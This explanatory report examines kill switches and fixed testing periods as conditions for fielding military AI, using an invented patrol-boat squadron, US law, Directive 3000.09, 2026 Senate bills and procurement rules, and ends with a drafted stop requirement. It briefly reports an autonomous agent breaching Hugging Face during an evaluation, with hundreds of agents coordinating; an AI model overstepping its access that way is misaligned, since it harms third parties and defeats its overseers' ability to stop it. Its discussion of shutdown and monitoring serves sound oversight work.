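# Kill switches and testing periods as conditions for fielding military AI

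## What are a commander's kill switch and testing window?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer vehicles, recognise targets, propose strikes and write orders. A commander can refuse to take such a system into service until it has a kill switch and has completed a testing window. A kill switch is any means an authorised person can use to stop a deployed system from acting, whether by cutting its power, ending its mission or withdrawing its access to other machines. A testing window is a fixed period of testing that must end before the unit accepts the system. Both conditions apply at fielding, when a developer or procurement office hands a system to an operational unit for real use rather than trials.

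In American politics, "kill switch" usually refers to a way of shutting down civilian AI. Senator John Kennedy, who wanted AI laboratories to build mechanisms for shutting down their own agents, described it as "basically an emergency shut-off", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*. Paul blocked the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful commercial systems. It covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from it the year before, and in late November 2026 it was still in committee, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In both proposals the developer operates the switch, whereas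 a naval officer needs one that acts on her own boats within seconds. The software that steers a small boat would also probably fall below both of the Act's thresholds.

### Who is asking

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a special forces conference in Tampa that he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit. He said people would need confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported the remark in May. It also reported some opposing pressure from Bradley's superior, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had told SpaceX employees in January that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

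Bradley described a kind of confidence, without asking for a switch or a number of days. A commander can justify that confidence only if she knows how often the system goes wrong and what she can do when it does. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks commanders have their own reasons to want that confidence. In SecurityWeek's fuller version of the AP story, she says they want lethal effects at scale but also want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and mistaken targets.

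Testing time became a political issue in June 2026. President Trump had told the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego responded with a letter warning against any revision that shortens testing or limits commanders' judgment over the use of force, according to his office. DefenseScoop covered the letter in *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

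By September, politicians in both parties were alarmed about AI more broadly. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, backed kill switches for AI systems that behave dangerously. Trump had earlier said he favoured them too, according to the Hindustan Times article *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. These proposals concern AI in general, so they are weaker evidence of a military demand than Bradley's remark or Gallego's letter.

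### The patrol boats

From here on, this report uses an invented squadron as its example. A supplier offers the squadron's commander 20 uncrewed patrol boats that navigate and recognise targets by AI. The boats come with an AI agent, a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The agent drafts and then sends the boats' taskings, the orders for where each boat goes and what it looks for. The boats, at least, are plausible, since Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to create autonomous armed jet skis.

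The commander sets two terms. A switch must bring any boat to its safe state within 5 seconds in 99.9 percent of commands, and she wants 90 days of testing before she accepts anything. (Her 90 days have no connection with Trump's deadline for the directive.)

A safe state is the condition a system should enter when someone stops it. It might be drifting, loitering, returning to base or, for some weapons, self-destruction. We will use drifting as the safe state for these boats, with the engine out of gear and any weapon locked. Drifting is simple to achieve and check, but it may not stay safe for long in a shipping lane with a strong tide.

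The 5-second limit applies to stop latency, the time from the operator's command until the system reaches its safe state. At 30 knots a boat covers about 77 metres in that time, and it will coast further with the engine out of gear. The limit does not include the time the operator takes to notice a problem. If the watch officer needs half a minute to see that a boat has turned towards a ferry, the boat will have travelled more than 450 metres by then.

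For a single boat, the 99.9 percent figure allows one late or missed stop in every thousand commands. If the commander wants to stop all 20 boats at once, and misses on different boats are independent, the chance that every boat stops in time is 0.999 to the 20th power, or about 98 percent. In roughly one fleet-wide stop in fifty, at least one boat would stop late or not at all.

### Limiting harm and estimating its frequency

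The kill switch limits harm once something has gone wrong, while the testing window gives an estimate of how often things go wrong. People easily confuse the two because both are called "safety", but a little algebra makes the difference clear.

A dangerous failure is behaviour that could cause unintended harm if nobody stopped it. Let *r* be the number of dangerous failures per boat per day of running, and *q* the share of them that someone stops in time. Let *a* be the average harm from a failure that someone stops, and *b* the average harm from one that runs its course. Then:

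expected harm per boat-day = *r* × [*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*]

As a made-up example, suppose a dangerous failure happens once in 600 boat-days, and a failure left to run does a hundred times the harm of one that someone stops. Twenty boats running every day for 90 days make 1,800 boat-days, so the testers should expect to see about three failures. If someone stops 99.9 percent of failures in time, the bracket comes to about 1.1*a*, compared with 100*a* without a switch. To match the expected harm with a switch, a developer without one would have to make failures about 91 times rarer, or one in about 54,600 boat-days. That is about 30 times the number of boat-days in the whole testing window.

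That is a strong argument for the switch, but it assumes an optimistic value of *q*. The commander's 99.9 percent applies only after someone gives the command. If her crew notice only half of the failures in time, *q* falls to about 0.5 and the bracket rises to about 51*a*, even though the mechanism meets her specification.

Some of the 90 days must therefore go to testing the switch and the people who use it. Testers do this with a controllability check, which measures whether people can direct, interrupt and stop a system under stated conditions, such as at night with one tired operator watching all 20 boats. The rest of the window is for lowering *r*, which falls only when the developer fixes the faults that testers find. Because a fix can break something else, the testers then need to run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still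 works.

An estimate of *r* holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. A system's operating envelope is the set of places, times, targets and conditions for which it is approved. If a boat behaved well for 90 days in a calm bay, its approval should cover only calm bays. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former Chief AI Officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for maps and satellite imagery, argues that evaluators should score a model statistically against the variables of a particular mission and accredit it for particular uses, rather than approve it for all government work.

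The "Red October" of the title comes from the film *The Hunt for Red October*, in which a Soviet captain has the safety features on his torpedoes switched off. The torpedoes miss, home in on the nearest large source of sound and sink his own ship, although nothing in them has malfunctioned. A dangerous failure, in the sense used above, can be a machine working as programmed in a situation where nobody wanted that behaviour, and testers who only look for broken parts will not find this kind of failure.

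Some failures will also be over before a person can react, so engineers can add a runtime monitor. This is a simple, separately verified component that checks whether an AI system is within set limits and overrides it when it isn't. On the boats, it might cut the engine whenever the satellite position falls outside a box on the chart. A monitor is not a kill switch, because no person operates it, but the two can share machinery and a safe state.

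Another reason to want both conditions together is that testing an AI system can do damage if nobody can stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The incident began during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast. The squadron's switch therefore has to work on the first day of the window, before anyone has measured how well it works.

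### What "off" means for three kinds of system

Shutting down a weapon or vehicle with autonomous functions has physical consequences, because the machine has weight and speed and may carry an explosive charge. An aircraft that loses power, for example, falls. The hardest case is an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, distinguishes it from a human-supervised weapon, whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement, and a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only what an operator has selected. A weapon therefore counts as "supervised" only if its operators can halt it, and they usually need a radio link to do so.

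An operator cannot stop a weapon when the link to it breaks or an enemy jams the signal. The weapon then follows its lost-link behaviour, the actions its makers programmed for that case. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for something to strike). Just Security describes it as able to operate where radio control is impossible. Ukraine benefited from lost-link behaviour in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the target groups on their screens, and each drone could still adjust its flight path after losing the pilot's signal. Carrying on was the right choice for that mission, but a squadron patrolling among fishing boats would more likely want its weapons to break off the attack if they lost contact.

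A machine's class also depends on how people choose to run it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, and Just Security concludes that the drone could be an autonomous weapon but reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one. The patrol boats are also semi-autonomous weapons if they are armed and a person approves every shot, and a change of settings could make them autonomous.

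A decision-support system is software that recommends targets, plans or orders for a person to approve. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used one in Operation Epic Fury, working with Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Switching such a system off is mechanically simple, because someone closes the program and nothing in the air or on the water changes course. But plans that officers have already approved stay in force, and somebody has to find out which of them rested on bad advice.

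After a commander turns an AI system off, people also have to do its work by hand. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer service members, according to a case study cited by SecurityWeek. This suggests that a headquarters that has grown used to the software may hesitate to turn it off, because the people who would replace it are no longer there.

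Stopping an AI agent that can issue orders through software means ending its running processes and revoking the passwords and permissions it uses to reach other systems. This must be done for every copy of the agent. According to Hindustan Times, the Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents coordinating with one another, so ending one process would have left the others running.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If the commander cuts off her planning agent at noon, the 20 boats will keep carrying out the taskings it sent at 11:59, so she also needs a way to cancel those. Some actions cannot be reversed. According to AP, Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command told a congressional committee that his troops had used AI "bots" to convert top secret intelligence to a secret classification within seconds, so that drone operators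 could have it. If such a bot lets through a line that should have stayed top secret, switching it off does not undo the disclosure to people who have already read the line.

The commander could also remove the agent's permission to send taskings, so that it only drafts them for her signature. It would then be a decision-support system running on the same model, slower but much easier to stop. The industry is moving the other way, toward what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Just Security finds it unclear where such use would fall among the Pentagon's categories of autonomy.

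## What do law and military policy already require?

None of the main treaties, statutes or published policies requires a kill switch and a testing period in the form a commander wants, with a stop time, a reliability figure and a number of days. Several contain parts of what she wants, and she can rely more on the parts that are harder to remove. A state has to leave a treaty to escape it, and a legislature has to vote to change a statute. A defence department can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, and a political declaration is not legally binding.

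### Treaties

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those conducting an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or if they can expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The protocol dates from 1977 and has more than 170 member states. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

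Article 57's duty to stop an attack falls on people and begins when they learn that the facts have changed. This duty does not by itself require every weapon to have an off switch, since artillery shells can't be recalled and Article 57 does not outlaw artillery. On a narrow reading, only those who are able to stop the attack must do so, and a gunner whose shell is already in the air has broken no rule. A broader reading relies on the article's requirement that commanders take all feasible precautions when they choose weapons and methods. Under that reading, a commander who could do the job with either a boat she can recall or one she can't should send the one she can recall.

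The broader reading seems better for weapons that stay active for hours, because far more can change in that time than during the flight of a shell. But it is still an interpretation. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the Red Cross recommended new rules to ensure that people supervise these weapons and can intervene and deactivate them in time, which suggests that the existing text does not plainly require this.

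Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the closest treaty law comes to requiring tests. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article lets each state choose how to do this and doesn't mention trials. Lawyers still need evidence, because they can't judge whether an autonomous boat can tell a naval launch from a trawler until someone has measured it. But the review covers only whether the weapon is lawful, so a boat that breaks down every week could still pass.

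The most exact rules on stopping a weapon concern mines. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An equivalent rule for an uncrewed boat would require it to become harmless within an hour of losing its control link. The same article forbids using torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

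Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, adds maximum failure rates. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it inert, for instance when a battery runs down. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work.

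That last figure matches the commander's 99.9 percent, and two fairly ordinary mechanisms can reach it together. If the first fails in one mine in ten and the back-up independently fails in one in 100, both fail in one in 1,000. A boat with two independent ways to stop, each working 97 percent of the time, would also narrowly meet her figure, provided both were fast enough.

These rules do not bind the squadron or its supplier, because patrol boats are not mines. A scattered mine also has no kill switch, since a timer or a dying battery disables it without a person's command. But the mine rules show that states that want to can agree on a time limit and a failure rate for a weapon that acts without its user.

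### American law and Directive 3000.09

The US Congress has made testing a legal condition only for large programmes. Section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until it has completed its initial operational tests. These are field trials under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan beforehand, and afterwards reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

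The statute is a weak basis for a testing window because it sets no minimum length and controls production rather than fielding. It even provides for a report when the department puts a weapon into use before the decision on full production. Twenty small boats would also almost certainly cost too little to count as a major programme.

Smaller weapons fall under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons however the department buys them, and several of its provisions concern stopping them.

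The controls must give trained operators clear procedures "to activate and deactivate system functions". This requires an off switch, but a menu that takes a minute to work through could satisfy it. A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. This second rule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so it is closer to a runtime monitor than a kill switch.

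The directive also repeats the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020. The "governable" principle requires the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This principle is the closest to a general kill-switch rule, and it applies to all of the department's AI, not only weapons.

The directive sets a standard for how fast a stop must work only in its glossary, which defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An engineer can convert that standard into seconds for a given situation. For example, a boat that turns towards a ferry 300 metres away at 30 knots will reach it in about 19 seconds. If the stop takes 5 seconds to work, the watch officer has at most 14 seconds to notice and react, and less after allowing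 for coasting. But the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised, and supervision matters mainly because some supervised weapons can skip the Pentagon's senior review.

In that review, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, they verify, among other things, that the deactivation procedures are clear and that testing has assessed reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate section on testing, so a waiver would not cancel the duty to test, but the three officials would no longer check that the testing was done.

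The testing section requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic trials both during development and in operational conditions. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed and appears only when the parts work together. They must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system's algorithms.

After initial operational testing, the department must test any further change to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. This is in effect a regression test. New operating states need further tests, and a change to the "state transition matrix", the table of which states can follow which, may require a new operational test of the whole system. On the patrol boats, drifting would be one state and patrolling another. If an update let a boat go from drifting back to patrolling without an operator's command,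 that change to the matrix would defeat the kill switch. A change like that should always require a new operational test, not just one that "may" be required.

The directive sets no stop time, reliability figure or minimum test period. It requires "sufficient confidence" and the reduction of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but does not define either phrase. This is reasonable because the same text has to cover both homing missiles and robotic vessels, and a 5-second stop limit that suits a boat would be useless for a missile that hits its target within three seconds. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so any numbers would be in other documents.

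The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, which make up much of what the squadron would buy. It therefore does not cover the planning agent or a boat that only carries cameras. The "governable" principle does apply to the agent, but it does not prescribe a test.

If the supplier mounts a gun, the boats become weapons and the testing section applies. A boat that fires only at targets an operator has selected is exempt from the senior review, provided it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. If the supplier builds in such a mode, the boat generally needs the review even if the squadron promises never to use that mode. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend uncrewed vessels and fire only at equipment, not people. The supplier could therefore arm the boats to shoot down incoming drones by themselves without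 the senior review, but the boats would still need testing.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The Pentagon can change the directive at any time without a vote, as ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out. The letter, which the advocacy group sent to the two armed services committees in Congress, also objects that nobody has defined the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

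The Pentagon may already have revised the directive. President Trump ordered the revision in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June 2026, with a 90-day deadline that passed on 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the deadline. No revised text seems to have become public by late November, so the 2023 version is still the latest that outsiders can read. They can't tell whether a new version would keep the deactivation procedures or shorten the tests. The order to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" doesn't specify which barriers are unnecessary.

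A finished revision could also go unannounced for a while. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg News later obtained the doctrine, an unclassified document that the department does not release. According to Bloomberg's report, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes people as initiating actions now but envisages a future in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

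Such a change would make the kill switch far more important, because stopping an action would be the only control the operator had left. An inattentive operator causes a delay when a person has to start each action, but lets the action go ahead when the AI starts it and a person only watches.

### The bills of 2026

Congress could give the directive's requirements the force of law. In May and June 2026, five senators introduced bills on military AI, hoping to influence the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defence policy bill. Just Security describes the bills as one of the first serious congressional efforts to set safeguards in this area.

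Two of the bills are easy to confuse because both came out on 8 June and both contain long passages from Directive 3000.09. One is Senator Adam Schiff's S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. The other is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced and whose text is on Coons's website. The two bills would treat the patrol boats differently.

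Schiff's bill has a stronger stop provision than the directive. It would require clear procedures for operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions", whereas the directive mentions only deactivating functions. The bill would also bar an uncrewed weapon that loses radio contact from selecting and engaging any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2012 version of the directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 version dropped it. Schiff's bill would restore the rule and extend it to autonomous weapons. The rule is the most useful provision in any of the bills for a squadron among fishing boats, because it applies when a remote switch cannot work.

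The HALO Act would also make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, with ultimate control over the use of force. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, that means a fleet commander or someone higher, rather than the squadron's commander, because her superiors also hold such authority. An officer that senior will not be watching when a boat turns towards a ferry. The bill gives the termination procedures to trained operators, so the switch itself would stay nearer the boats.

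Schiff's bill would require quarterly cyber tests and trials with a realistic civilian presence. The closest it comes to a controllability check is an optional provision under which testers "may" also check whether operators have enough time to use their judgment and can reject the system's recommendations.

The Coons–Reed bill is more favourable to the technology. It would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. Operators would have to keep a means to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". One under secretary would carry out the reviews before prototyping and before fielding, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs only for the latter. The directive requires three approvals at each stage.

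The bill's testing section sets no minimum testing period, but each verification would expire after three years, so the Pentagon couldn't rely on an old approval indefinitely. Three years is still a long time for software built on a language model, because the developer may replace the model several times in that period. The bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" as already verified.

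The exceptions are more worrying. Under the directive, supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against equipment targets do not need senior review, but the department still has to test them. The Coons–Reed text excludes these weapons from the bill's general policy, and its testing section covers only systems under that policy, so the bill would not require testing them. Unless the directive's testing section remained in force alongside the new law, fewer safeguards would apply to boats that shoot down drones in their own defence than apply now.

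Another exception covers weapons that no one continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense could allow one after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This has some merit, because a well-tested machine might do less harm than a tired operator. But it would let a strong test record replace supervision altogether, which our commander rejects by asking for both conditions.

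The bill applies to AI capabilities as well as weapons, so it might cover the planning agent. However, its exceptions include autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The drafters may have copied this exception from the directive without noticing the conflict.

Other senators preferred outright bans on certain uses. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office lists three prohibited uses of AI, beginning with the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also forbid domestic surveillance and most fully autonomous weapons. Such bans don't help a commander who wants to know whether she can stop a system that is legal.

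The Senate Armed Services Committee based its text mainly on the Coons–Reed bill, but also took substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would require "methods for intervention or termination" and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. Operators would get adequate monitoring data, and the system would record how it selected targets. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might help commanders more than another statement of principle, because a squadron that tests 20 boats for 90 days otherwise learns only from its own boats.

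Kelly's amendment would write the 2023 directive into law, which would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the review on its own. But the directive has never required a person to approve each shot, and the committee's text also largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) therefore probably goes too far in describing the amendment as effectively overriding Trump's memorandum by preserving human involvement in the "kill chain".

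It would also require the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that these systems work as expected against adaptive enemies, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association notes. Section 917 of the Senate bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That command would know the systems well, but its job would also be to get them into service.

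None of these provisions is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from 17 November, reports that the House passed its version of the NDAA on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version failed a procedural vote on 14 July, and the full Senate has not taken it up since. Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

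If Congress does not finish both bills by 3 January 2027, they expire and Congress starts again under Democratic committee leaders. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the provisions he wrote with Coons would have a good chance of returning. A commander deciding about her boats this winter cannot rely on any of these provisions.

### Allies, China and the United Nations

The principles NATO adopted with its AI strategy in 2021 closely resemble the American ones. Under "governability", allies agree that they should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Under "reliability", they agree to test AI within well-defined uses throughout its life. An officer can cite both principles in an argument with a supplier, but neither sets a measurable standard for testing a boat.

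Britain has gone further in turning principles into instructions for staff. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, came out in November 2024 and binds the Ministry of Defence as internal policy. It covers AI across defence, including software that is not a weapon, so a British squadron's planning agent would be covered, as its boats are. Project teams must assess ethical risks and gather test evidence, and senior officers for responsible AI oversee the process. The evidence required depends on the project's risk, which is sensible, but a commander who wanted a 90-day testing period would still have to argue for it.

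Outside the alliance, the broadest text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding. It calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" and for safeguards against failure, such as deactivation. It also says that states should make sure critical safety features have not deteriorated in systems that keep learning after fielding.

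China's definition of an unacceptable weapon includes that nobody can stop it once it has started operating. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China listed this "impossibility for termination" as one of five characteristics of such weapons. The others were lethality, full autonomy throughout the task, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect.

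China's paper appears to class a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, one of which is that it cannot be shut down. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the category by fitting almost any means of shutting the weapon down, however slow or unreliable, which makes the rule less strict than it first appears. The paper's description of acceptable weapons is more demanding because it requires that people be able to suspend them at any time, but it gives no way to test whether they can.

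The UN talks take place under the same convention as the 1996 mine protocol, and its members decide by consensus. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, which resembles setting an operating envelope. The group then had to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty, and report to a review conference due in November 2026. Even if the conference endorsed every element, navies would not be bound immediately. States would still have to negotiate a protocol by consensus, and each would then have to accept it.

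## Who can impose the conditions, and who should hold the switch?

No law sets the commander's terms, so she has to use her own position to secure them, but a field commander rarely buys anything. A programme office chooses the boats, and in the United States only a contracting officer with a written warrant can bind the government to a contract. If she wants a 5-second stop, the supplier doesn't have to provide it until that officer writes the figure into the contract. She can influence the terms at every stage from the first request to the first patrol, but someone can overrule her at each one, and a late objection causes everyone more trouble than an early one.

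### From the first request to the first patrol

The easiest place to set a condition is the statement of need, in which a unit describes a problem and what a solution must do. A stop time in that document can become a requirement, then a contract term and then a test. The unit's superiors can remove it before the statement leaves the fleet, and the Navy's requirements staff can remove it after that. The services have had more say over their own requirements since August 2025, when the Pentagon ordered an end to its joint process for validating them. A programme manager may later ask to relax the stop time because meeting it costs too much.

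The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, contains wording she can use. It requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A kill switch is an obvious form of corrective action. But a superior who thinks 90 days is too long can answer her with the memorandum's line about unnecessary barriers.

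Her next chance comes when officials decide which risks to accept. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, an official with the right authority must accept the risk from each known hazard before the system exposes people to it. The programme manager accepts low and medium risks, and more senior acquisition executives accept "serious" and "high" ones. For those two levels, a user representative, which is a command that speaks for the people who will operate the system, must also formally concur. That command must be a peer of the official who accepts the risk, so it will be far senior to a squadron. Our commander would have to persuade it to withhold its concurrence, and the service's leaders could then press it to concur.

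The kill switch can affect who has to sign for the risk. A boat that rams a ferry could kill people, which puts the hazard in the worst severity class. On the standard's default scale, the risk is high if the chance of this happening over the boat's life is at least one in 1,000, serious if it is lower but at least one in a million, and medium below that. A supplier who assumes that the crew will always notice trouble and press the switch in time can argue that the risk is only medium. The programme manager may then accept it without asking any user, so the commander should ask what the supplier has assumed about her crew.

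MIL-STD-882E also grades software by how much control it has. Software that runs dangerous machinery with no possibility of intervention gets the top grade, "autonomous". If independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, the grade drops to "semi-autonomous". Even so, where the worst outcome is death, both grades call for the same level of analysis and testing, the most rigorous in the standard. If the developer skips that work, the standard treats the software's contribution to risk as high.

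The US Army requires two further approvals before fielding. Its Test and Evaluation Command issues a safety release before soldiers handle a new system, even in a trial. The release lists the hazards and the limits soldiers must observe. A materiel release then certifies that the equipment is fit to hand over. If the equipment falls short, the Army can grant a conditional materiel release, which sets out the shortcomings, a plan for fixing them and the restrictions on use. The receiving command must agree to these terms.

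This is probably the closest American practice comes to what our commander wants. A conditional release could let her squadron train with the boats at once but bar armed patrols until the 90 days were over. But her squadron is naval, and the Navy works differently. She could ask its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which examines armed systems, to recommend restrictions. Even in the Army, the agreement comes from a major command, so a senior officer in a hurry can accept terms that the unit dislikes. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can also waive requirements not set by statute.

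Britain gives some officers more authority to stop unsafe activities. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, and an official review found serious failures in how the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had managed safety. The ministry then introduced duty holders, named officers who are personally accountable for risks to life in the activities they run. A duty holder who finds a risk intolerable must stop the activity or refer the decision to a more senior duty holder. A squadron commander might not be a duty holder, but she could find out who was and send that officer a written warning that the boats sometimes stop late, which would be hard to ignore.

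Once the boats arrive, the commander can set conditions through the concept of operations, the document that describes how a unit will use its equipment. She can write the operating envelope into it, for example by allowing no more than five boats per operator and keeping them out of the ferry lane at night. She can set similar limits through the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fire or use other force. American commanders can generally make these rules stricter for their own units but not looser. Her superiors can rewrite both documents, and are most likely to when they are short of ships.

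Her last resort is to leave the boats at the pier. Commanding officers routinely decide what equipment is fit to use, and they aren't expected to sail with a broken radar. But a superior can order her to use the boats, and American military law presumes that orders are lawful. An officer who disobeys a lawful order can face a court-martial. An order to patrol with boats that take 8 seconds to stop is not unlawful in itself, but an order to let them fire when they can't tell fishing boats from targets probably would be. Refusing still has some value, because a superior who overrules her must give the order in his own name, knowing what she has reported.

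### Writing a requirement that someone can test

The requirement "it must have a kill switch" is as loose as Directive 3000.09's wording on deactivation. A better requirement leaves two people who watch the same trial no room to disagree about whether the boat passed. For the squadron, it might read:

1. The watch officer on duty and the squadron commander can each stop one boat, a chosen group or all 20 with a single action, without anyone's consent. Fleet headquarters can do so through a separate channel. Nobody else can.
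2. A stop takes the engine out of gear, locks any weapon and deletes every tasking on the boat, including those it has not yet begun. The lights, position beacon, pumps and data recorder keep running.
3. The boat reaches its safe state within 5 seconds of the person's action.
4. It does so in at least 99.9 percent of commands, shown at 95 percent confidence, in each of the conditions in clause 5 separately.
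5. The conditions are calm water by day, two-metre waves at night, all 20 boats at full speed, loss of satellite positioning, and jamming of the main radio link by a transmitter of stated power at a stated distance.
6. In its safe state the boat drifts, shows the lights of a vessel that cannot manoeuvre and reports its position every 10 seconds.
7. The boat stays stopped through a power failure, a computer restart or a new tasking. Only the commander or her deputy, acting together with the watch officer, can release it.
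8. One further command ends every running copy of the planning agent and withdraws its access to the boats within 5 seconds.

Some of this wording is meant to close loopholes. In clause 3, a supplier would rather start the clock when the boat receives the signal, which would leave a 4-second transmission delay out of the results. Clause 2 keeps the beacon and lights running because the simplest way to stop a boat is to cut all its power, which would leave an unlit obstacle in the water at night.

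The word "separately" in clause 4 keeps a supplier who can choose the mix of trials from hiding a weak result by adding easy ones. Suppose testers command 900 stops in calm water without a miss and 100 stops under jamming with one miss. The combined rate is one miss in 1,000, which matches the commander's figure, but the rate under jamming is one in 100. The 95 percent confidence level sets how strong the evidence must be, so it largely determines how many trial stops someone has to pay for.

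Clause 5 depends on the boat having a second link. If an enemy jams both links, no command will get through and clause 3 cannot be met, so a separate requirement has to define what the boat does when it loses contact. Clause 8 is separate from clause 1 because the commander may want to stop the agent but keep the boats on patrol under human orders.

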